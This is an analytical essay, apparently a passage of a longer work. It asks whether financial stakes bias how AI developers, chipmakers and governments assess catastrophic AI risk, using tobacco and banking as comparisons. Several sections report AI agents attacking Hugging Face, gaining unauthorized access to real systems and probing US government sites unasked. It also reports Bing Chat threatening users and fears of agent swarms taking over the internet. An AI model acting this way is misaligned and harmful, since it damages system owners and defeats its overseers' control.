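Researchers can run part of that test on AI now, because the warnings are on record and nobody yet knows which are right. If AI companies behave as the cigarette makers did, they will play down catastrophic risk, and do so more forcefully as governments come closer to acting.

AI companies have most of what they would need to run a campaign of doubt like the tobacco industry's. Large corporations build the technology and could lose a lot to regulation. The danger has no precedent, so the evidence will stay arguable for years, and companies could quote respectable scientists who sincerely doubt it. By 2018, Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had publicly doubted warnings about superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than humans). But neither company ran anything like the tobacco campaign,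 and hardly anyone at the time was proposing a rule that would have cost them money.

### Asking for more evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) think the debate over AI rules has begun to follow the "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The playbook's usual argument is that there isn't enough evidence to act. In 2024, for example, several members of Congress urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to reject a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that policy must rest on empirical evidence.

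They print three unattributed statements that are hard to tell apart and invite the reader to guess who made them. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from the letter to Newsom.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who ask for more evidence to stall sound the same as those who, like Dow Corning, are right that the evidence is thin. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one group. Those who call for it include Narayanan and Kapoor, whose income doesn't depend on selling AI and who argue that estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate.

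Their more telling finding concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which seventeen experts ask for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of them had ties to companies that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had cofounded AI businesses. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but still didn't say what these were. Readers couldn't take the authors' interests into account, as with the reviews of passive smoking. But a single article, unlike those reviews, offers no comparison group, and the other twelve authors put their names to the same text.

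Casper and colleagues also argue that if regulators must wait for evidence, and companies decide how much of it outsiders see, then companies largely decide when regulation starts, whatever their motives. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Robert Kehoe's laboratory had similar control over the evidence about lead.

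### The developers raise the alarm

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. At about the same time, its main rival, Anthropic, reported that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its monitoring and security standards "must stay ahead" of the risks. For two weeks OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for the models closest to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones continued.

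OpenAI paused its frontier model training at an awkward time. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its revenue had risen from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. The company therefore had strong financial reasons to call the July break-in a fluke.

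The pause may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the delay would affect only later ones. Some online commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, because a pause for safety looks the same to them as one for technical reasons.

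On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

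Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and this could outpace anyone's ability to control the result. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the possible damage would keep growing after that. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them.

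Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. He said pacing does not mean halting training.

Rivals agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes Sam Altman as saying "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk as saying "Dario is right". Senior researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already been saying similar things.

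The tobacco comparison fails here because the heads of the cigarette companies privately agreed on a message of reassurance, while the heads of competing AI companies publicly agreed on a message of alarm in September 2026. They did so when two of their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and members of Congress were angry. Few businesses depend on AI more than frontier developers do, so if economic dependence always led people to play down danger in public, these developers should have been the last to speak.

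### What the stock market did on Monday

Amodei's essay came out on a Saturday. Share prices on 14 September, the next trading day, show which companies investors thought a slowdown would hurt.

| What the company does | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Designs or makes chips | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.8%, Micron −5.3% |
| Supplies chipmakers with equipment or materials | ASML −7.3%, Aixtron −11.2%, Soitec −12.6% |
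| Buys chips for its own data centers (morning prices) | Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% |

The figures for the buyers come from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. The rest come from another Yicai report, 郑 (2026), *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why the two sides diverged. If AI keeps improving fast, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centers to meet demand. If it slows, they can stop building and collect income from the ones they already own. Their capital expenditure then falls and their cash flow rises, as Amazon's did when it stopped adding warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia's revenue comes from that capital expenditure, so it falls too.

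The same reasoning may explain why equipment suppliers fell furthest. A chipmaker that owns 100 machines might buy 20 more each year to keep up with growing orders. If orders stop growing, it still sells as many chips as before but buys no extra machines. A slowdown that only flattens Nvidia's sales could therefore eliminate most of the equipment suppliers' new business.

Other news could account for some of the losses. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. But expensive oil and higher rates would normally also hurt Microsoft and Meta, whose shares rose. Nvidia had also been falling before the essay appeared. Its shares lost 8.3% over the five trading days that ended on 14 September, including about 5% in the first four, the week of Coxon's resignation.

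Investors were pricing the chance that somebody would slow AI down, so none of this shows what they think of catastrophic risk. Nvidia's shareholders lost $177 billion in a day, although no AI system did anything new that day. If a real slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, the 3.4% fall is consistent with investors raising the probability of a slowdown by about seven percentage points. They could have done that while believing the danger was imaginary, as long as they thought other people believed in it. Luria doubted that any slowdown was happening, since no developer had announced a halt to training.

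### Jensen Huang's answer

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded at a public event that same Monday. 郑 reports that he praised Coxon's courage, agreed with the suggestion that the calls for a slowdown had mixed motives, and said the current panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. A week earlier, Huang had said that cybersecurity would probably be AI's next big use, because companies would need AI to defend themselves against AI.

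Huang accepted that AI is dangerous, but his remedy was more AI, which runs on chips, and he rejected the slowdown, which would reduce chip orders. A chipmaker showing solution aversion would respond this way, but Huang could also be right. Amodei, who wants the slowdown, likewise says that well-built AI will be among the best defenses against AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously.

It is tempting to conclude that people voice the danger freely unless their revenue needs uninterrupted spending on chips. Huang fits, and so do Amodei and Altman, who buy computing power and don't sell chips. Several other people don't fit:

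- Musk rents data center capacity to Anthropic, so a slowdown could cost him a large customer, and he endorsed the call at once.
- Yann LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. He said so at Meta too, when he had a different employer and a different stake.
- Judging by their share prices, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta stood to gain from a slowdown. The idea would predict that they'd lead the call for one, but it came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which need better models to justify their valuations.

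A handful of executives is too few to establish a pattern, but how much a proposed remedy would hurt their companies seems to explain their positions better than the size of their stake does. Amodei later wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it by stopping alone for six weeks, but none of it if its rivals stopped too. A leading developer therefore has less to lose by being frank about the danger when the remedy is a rule that also binds its rivals. Nvidia would sell fewer chips whether one developer stopped or all of them did.

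This also predicts that developers will be frank about the danger but resist remedies that would cost them their business even if everyone complied. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This fits the prediction but doesn't show much about why he holds that view, because he also has reasons unrelated to revenue, such as cures for disease and the prospect of authoritarian states building AI first.

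### What the developers did next

OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had done things nobody had asked for while searching federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it had more safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses. OpenAI was under no government order to stop, since President Trump had just ruled out a slowdown.

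Anthropic's measures became public on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the two main ones. The company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on better ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

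These steps are expensive, which makes it harder to believe that the warnings were only talk. But six weeks is a modest response to the danger the companies describe, in which a swarm of agents might seize the internet within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks developers should stop using any of their computing power to improve models.

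Developers also face strong financial pressure not to delay. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending to scale up AI over five years, which developers can repay only by outselling each other. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay, and Mills expects stock market listings to push developers to keep producing better models. On Bénabou and Tirole's theory, a listing should also give employees less reason to deny bad news, because they can sell their shares. A newly listed developer might therefore recognize the danger more clearly but still do less to address it.

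Kokotajlo is still invited to speak to employees of AI companies, and he told Mills that he hears them ask, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" That doesn't sound like the closed groups in Bénabou's model, where colleagues' denial makes the truth harder to face. People who argue about whether to stop, and then carry on, are closer to the knowing gamblers, to use Coxon's own word.

### The risk that is left over

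A stake in AI can also bias developers in a subtler way, by inflating their estimate of how much risk careful work removes. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if nobody takes special care, and believes careful work removes 95% of that risk. The remaining chance is then 1%. If the evidence supports a reduction of only 50%, the remaining chance should be 10%. The developer would be understating it by a factor of ten, even though the initial 20% estimate would sound more alarmed than nearly everybody else's.

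Amodei's second essay relies heavily on *r*. He writes that the size of the risks depends on how developers build AI, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who favors much stricter limits, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He adds that Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set an example. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he and Amodei disagree about whether that will continue.

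Nobody can measure *r* for systems that don't exist yet, so the experiments on ambiguous patterns give reason to worry that estimates of it will be biased. A developer knows its own safety work well, likes the people who do it and has staked the company on it. But the events of 2026 count somewhat in Amodei's favor. When the agents misbehaved, including Anthropic's own, he concluded that existing precautions were not keeping up and asked for more time. Someone protecting a flattering estimate of *r* would more likely have called Hugging Face another company's mistake, which he specifically refused to do. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

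### The charge that developers exaggerate

Many critics think the AI industry's bias is to exaggerate catastrophic risks, not to discount them. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that follows automated decision-making in Europe. He contrasts AI executives with tobacco companies, which called for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk up harms that might happen one day, which makes today's harms seem small and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them.

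His main evidence is a sequence of events. Before 2023, American and European policy documents on AI risk dealt with problems such as discrimination and didn't mention the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and others signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives observed one. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the companies' voluntary rules. Some months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

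The sequence fits the charge, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made politicians take powerful AI seriously and the industry lobbied against costly rules, as industries usually do. Kayser-Bril has no memo like Hill & Knowlton's to show that executives planned the story, and he thinks it more likely that they noticed how well it worked.

He does notice that a technology company can contest a present harm it is being sued over and still talk freely about a future harm nobody can sue over. The opposition between denial and exaggeration leaves this out. A month before his article, experts for Meta and YouTube had told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. If companies reason this way, they should become less frank about catastrophe as it becomes a legal matter.

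Others accuse the developers of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's September essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's policy requests would suit a company trying to shut out competitors. Its head of public policy wants a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese rivals, and a national law requiring tests of frontier models, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

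Other requests would not. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed every rule. A company that hoped to capture its regulator would ask for one lenient federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. The record is mixed, but it seems to fit a company that wants regulation, and prefers the kinds it can accept, better than one trying to capture its regulator.

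### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all of these accusations clearly false. One of his arguments is that AI companies' leaders believed in the danger long before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he worked mainly on safety, and he worried that competing companies would neglect it. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race. The adviser remembers OpenAI's president repeatedly asking how they would raise more money and win.

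This refutes the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product. It is also the closest available substitute for the test of changing a person's stake, since his went from nothing to a very large fortune and he still warns of the same danger. It isn't a clean test, because the evidence changed too. If AI became much more alarming between 2013 and 2026, his concern should have grown, and a bias could have limited that growth without anyone noticing. His warnings may also be both sincere and useful to him, since he may welcome the rules that would follow.

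Alexander also says such a plot would be incredibly dumb, and the aftermath of Coxon's resignation supports him. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, so any executive who spoke of extinction to get gentle regulation was taking a considerable risk.

He also argues that experts without ties to AI companies are just as worried as those with them. If so, working at an AI company neither creates nor removes the fear, which would count against both the exaggeration charge and the discounting view.

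### Does an employer predict a belief?

Alexander's best figures come from a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now campaign about the danger. They are two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

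These figures show that many people outside the companies are worried, but not that outsiders and insiders are equally worried. Testing that would require asking both groups the same questions. Hinton is also an odd example of someone with no company tie, since he worked at Google until he resigned so he could speak about the danger.

An academic post is a poor indicator of independence in this field. Casper and colleagues cite research by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. If funding biases belief, it could have biased both groups, and a comparison between them would find little difference.

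Selection also makes it harder to tell how working at an AI company affects people's views of the danger. Kokotajlo left OpenAI although refusing to sign its non-disparagement agreement could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. When worried people leave, the remaining employees are less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic, by contrast, attracts people because they worry about AI, which raises the average level of worry there regardless of how the job affects them.

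Experts' views of the danger may depend more on what they know than on who pays them. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An expert can therefore be unconcerned because she hasn't encountered the argument, rather than because she has a motive to dismiss it. The causation might also run the other way, since people who already worry read more about safety than people who find the subject silly.

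Familiarity with the arguments about AI risk differs from the familiarity of the railway shunters, who underestimated routine dangers because they faced them every day. Knowing the arguments may alarm people, even if knowing the technology calms them, and staff at a frontier developer get a great deal of both. Suppose that hearing the arguments raises an employee's estimate of the risk by five percentage points and owning shares lowers it by five. A survey would show no difference between her and an outsider, and the bias would go undetected. Detecting it would require questioning the same researchers before and after they changed employers, and also asking what they had read.

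### Companies that use AI

Most businesses that depend on AI neither build it nor sell chips, and their chief executives rarely write essays about it. Their annual reports are the nearest substitute, since American public companies must use them to list whatever could seriously damage the business. In a 2025 study of more than 30,000 such filings from over 7,000 companies, Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share mentioning a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks. They increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI, but many of the passages were generic and gave little detail about the company's response.

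The tenfold rise in four years is weak evidence for the scrutiny view, that companies examined AI more as they used it more, because writing a risk down takes much less effort than examining it. Company lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss that the company warned them about. And a competitive risk is often the risk that rivals will adopt AI faster, which gives a company a reason to use more AI.

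A company's silence about extinction doesn't show that it discounts the risk. The reports exist to help investors decide which shares to hold, and a catastrophe that destroyed every company would give them no reason to prefer one to another. Two retailers could file the same report even if one put the chance of extinction at 10% and the other put it at zero. What a company spends to prepare for smaller AI failures would be a better guide than its filing to how seriously it takes the danger. For example, a bank that lets AI approve its loans could pay to keep enough trained staff to approve them by hand for a month.

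## How governments treat hazards that bring growth and revenue

A government can make every company within its borders slow down its work on AI, so discounting the danger has wider consequences when officials do it than when a single company does. Officials can come to depend on AI products through taxes, growth, jobs, campaign money and competition with other states, even though they answer to voters rather than shareholders and so should find bad news about those products easier to accept.

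### How dependence reaches an official

Tax revenue from AI matters most in small places. *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026) describes the case for data centers made by the investor Gavin Baker, who says they make up more than half of the local property-tax base in Quincy, Washington. The federal government could replace its revenue from the AI boom, but Quincy would struggle to replace half its tax base. Its mayor is in much the same position as the junior engineer in the earlier example. Turning a data center away would cost the town a lot of tax revenue and hardly change the chance of a catastrophe, because the company would build somewhere else.

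President Trump has used this argument himself. On 31 August 2026 he told communities refusing data centers that plenty of other places want them. In July, after New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium on new data centers, he wrote that other states would get the taxes and jobs, which he called "LIQUID GOLD". *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026) reproduces both posts. American states therefore compete with one another for data centers, even though none of them is competing with China.

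The construction jobs go mostly to electricians, plumbers, welders and other building workers, whose unions have become some of the industry's main allies. These workers know what they would lose if construction stopped. A slowdown might protect everyone else, including people not yet born, but they have no similar organization to represent them.

Growth should matter most to a president before an election, because he gets the credit for this year's growth and may have left office before any catastrophe. In 2026, however, the election also gave politicians a reason to distance themselves from AI. Basu cites a survey in which 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their own community, and Republicans in close races were backing away from the subject. Trump, by contrast, was still praising AI's "riches" on 6 November, days after the midterm elections had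 gone badly for his party (Porter, 2026, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*). Chasing votes is therefore a poor explanation of his position.

Campaign money can change policy without changing anyone's mind. Build American AI, a group linked to the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future, has $50 million to defend data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. If money like this helps five candidates who think AI is safe beat five who don't, the legislature's average estimate of the danger falls even though no legislator has revised their own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

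### The states and Philip Morris

The 1998 tobacco settlement gave American states a financial interest in cigarette sales, but no reason to doubt that cigarettes kill. The states had sued to recover what they spent on treating sick smokers, and four companies agreed to pay 46 of them $206 billion over 25 years. According to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*, the industry owed $246 billion through 2025, including payments to the four states that settled separately. The payments continue for as long as the companies sell cigarettes.

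Under the settlement's formula, a 10% fall in the companies' cigarette shipments cuts the yearly payment by 9.8%, before an adjustment for inflation. The states therefore receive more money from the settlement when Americans smoke more.

In March 2003 Nicholas Byron, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, ruled that Philip Morris had misled smokers about the dangers of "light" cigarettes and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee that the winners would be paid if the appeal failed. The Herald-Standard's *Multibillion-dollar lawsuit may spell delay in tobacco payments* reported that the company's general counsel said it was worth less than that, and that the company asked for a bond of $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Philip Morris also warned the states that it might miss its next settlement payment, about $2.6 billion due on 15 April.

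Many states had already counted on the money in their budgets. Some also planned to raise cash immediately by selling bonds backed by years of future tobacco payments. According to Governing, Virginia canceled a $767 million sale that April, and the ruling put a $2.3 billion sale in California at risk. Reclaim Democracy's *State tobacco dependence* reports that Kansas had meant to use a bond sale to close a $105 million budget gap.

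On 7 April, 37 attorneys general filed a brief asking Byron to lower the bond, arguing that it threatened the states' "vital interests" and could "interfere with government functions" (California Healthline, *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*). A week later he had reduced it, and Philip Morris promised to pay the states on time (Maine Attorney General, *Philip Morris Will Make Tobacco Settlement Payment on Time*, 2003). After a further dispute, the Illinois Supreme Court set the bond at a little over half the original sum, and in 2005 it threw out the verdict.

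The attorneys general's support for Philip Morris had limits. They told the company they would sue if it missed the payment, and the Washington State Attorney General pointed out that the brief also asked for a bond large enough to protect Illinois consumers. But if the reduced bond had proved too small, the smokers who won the case would have borne the loss, not the states.

### Did the money change what the states believed?

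It doesn't seem to have changed what they believed about smoking. The brief concerned the size of the bond, not the safety of cigarettes. In the same years many states raised their cigarette taxes, and in July 2003 New York banned smoking in nearly all bars and restaurants. The attorneys general behaved like the knowing gamblers in the earlier table, accepting a risk to some smokers' compensation in return for money their states needed.

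The attorneys general were less careful about Philip Morris's finances. The Bangor Daily News approved of Maine's refusal to sign their brief, because it "simply took the company at its word" that it couldn't afford both the bond and the payment. The parent company, Altria, had earned more than $11 billion the year before. Jeffrey Harris, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who testified for the smokers, said that Philip Morris could raise prices to cover the bond. An attorney general had little reason to check the company's warning, because the state could lose millions by ignoring it if it were true and would lose nothing by wrongly believing it.

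How much a state stood to lose was a poor predictor of whether it signed the brief backing Philip Morris. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, or about $9 per resident, but didn't sign. Oklahoma's attorney general, Drew Edmondson, spoke for the brief although his state stood to lose only about $8 per resident, while Maine, which stood to lose about $15 per resident, didn't sign. Illinois didn't sign either, but it was due to receive billions of dollars in punitive damages if the verdict stood.

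The states did little to help people quit smoking, which would have reduced their income from the settlement. *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…*, a statement from the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, reports that only 4% of the settlement money for the 2003 fiscal year went to tobacco prevention. The states may have been protecting their revenue, but most of them also had budget deficits that year, and prevention programs are easy to cut in any deficit.

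By 2003 it was generally accepted that smoking causes cancer, so an official who wanted to protect tobacco revenue could not credibly deny it. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that officials who depend on AI could more easily discount its dangers, because the evidence is much less settled.

### Booms, crashes and bank rules

Bank regulation offers a longer record of how governments treat a profitable hazard. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that legislators tighten financial rules after a crash, then officials loosen them as the economy recovers.

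Coffee attributes this to who organizes to lobby. Few of the millions of investors do, because each has only a little to lose from weak rules, while a few dozen large banks always do because strict rules could cost them a lot. A crash makes the public angry enough for ambitious politicians to pass a law over the banks' objections. When the anger fades, the banks continue to lobby over the law's details, its exemptions and the regulator's budget.

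Congress has several times tightened financial rules after a crisis and loosened them during a boom. It separated commercial from investment banking in 1933, repealed most of that separation in 1999, near the peak of the dot-com boom, and tightened accounting rules in 2002 after Enron's collapse. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. In 2018, after years of growth, it raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the weaker rules. The economist Jihad Dagher (2018) found the same pattern in ten booms and busts going back to the eighteenth century, but he chose famous disasters, so his evidence has the same weakness as the histories of tobacco, lead and oil.

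Other cases don't fit the curve. Congress loosened the rules for savings and loan associations in 1982, during a deep recession, when many of them were already insolvent. It relaxed the rules on selling shares in small companies in 2012, while unemployment was still above 8%. Both times it hoped this would bring a recovery, so governments may take risks in bad times as well as in good ones. Some legal scholars, such as Roberta Romano of Yale, also argue that laws passed in a panic are badly designed. If so, loosening them later can be a sensible correction.

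Coffee's account doesn't require anyone to misjudge the risk. Banks lobby and investors stay quiet because only the banks gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile. But officials did misjudge the risk before 2008. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages was likely to be contained. Neil Fligstein and colleagues later read the transcripts of the Fed's private meetings and found much the same confidence, so the officials weren't hiding a darker view. They attributed the mistake to the officials' reliance on economic models that largely left out how mortgages tied banks together. That was an honest error, but this explanation doesn't show why so few people looked for a better model during the boom.

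Coffee's curve predicts that rules on AI will stay loose until a crash. That fits 2025, when Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight on his first day in office. It fits 2026 less well. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that he brought back a safety review in June, in the middle of the boom and a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

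A stock market crash might also produce the wrong rules. After a crash caused by unpaid data center loans, the public would probably demand limits on lending, which would do nothing to keep AI under control. The curve works as a safeguard only if a country survives its disasters and can still pass laws afterwards.

### "Things that won't happen"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, reporters asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He said that "negative forces", which he did not name, were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but named no rules. He justified pressing on by saying that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI wins".

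He had given both an estimate of the danger and a reason to accept it, but either would have been enough. If the feared events won't happen, there is no danger to weigh against the race with China, and if the race matters enough, he could press on even if the danger were real. Estimating the danger at nearly zero while complaining about the remedy's drawbacks looks like solution aversion, though it could also be a politician using every argument he has.

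Trump went further the next day, calling fears of human extinction a "hoax", according to the headline of Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and his plea, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

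Trump sounded more worried in February 2024, when as a candidate he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". Between the two remarks, he gained a large political stake in AI and the evidence of danger grew. If the stake had not affected him, one would expect his estimate of the danger to have risen. The comparison is rough because in 2024 he was talking mostly about faked videos, and he has changed advisers since then. A politician's public statements are also weak evidence of what he believes.

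His administration has treated AI as more dangerous than these remarks suggest. Besides reviving the safety review, it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, and Trump boasted that he had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In August officials met the leading AI companies at the White House to clarify how the government reviews new models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules stayed secret, so outsiders can't tell which dangers they cover. The gap between words and actions could be a sign of lying, but officials could also fear AI cyberattacks and sincerely think extinction is a fantasy.

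Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, acknowledged the risks of AI but accepted them to keep the United States ahead of China. He said AI needs "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away". He opposed a moratorium because he believed China would overtake the United States, and he warned that an emergency session of Congress would lose the race.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, declined to estimate the danger. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quotes him telling developers, "I don't see what you see in the lab". He said he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should stop pretending they needed permission. This is a reasonable reply to a company that could stop on its own, though it ignores the developers' worry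 about losing ground to rivals that don't stop. Sacks also said the companies wanted to slow down partly to avoid lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. If so, liability law was already making them more careful.

### An accord without penalties

Sixteen days after the remark in Ireland, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed it too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document whose terms include "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting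 responsibility" for safety.

The White House's accord with AI companies is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing will happen, since a harmless product would not need four layers of control. It makes more sense as a way of accepting some risk in exchange for speed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But one page of voluntary promises would also suit a president who thought the danger was tiny and wanted the subject to go away before the midterms.

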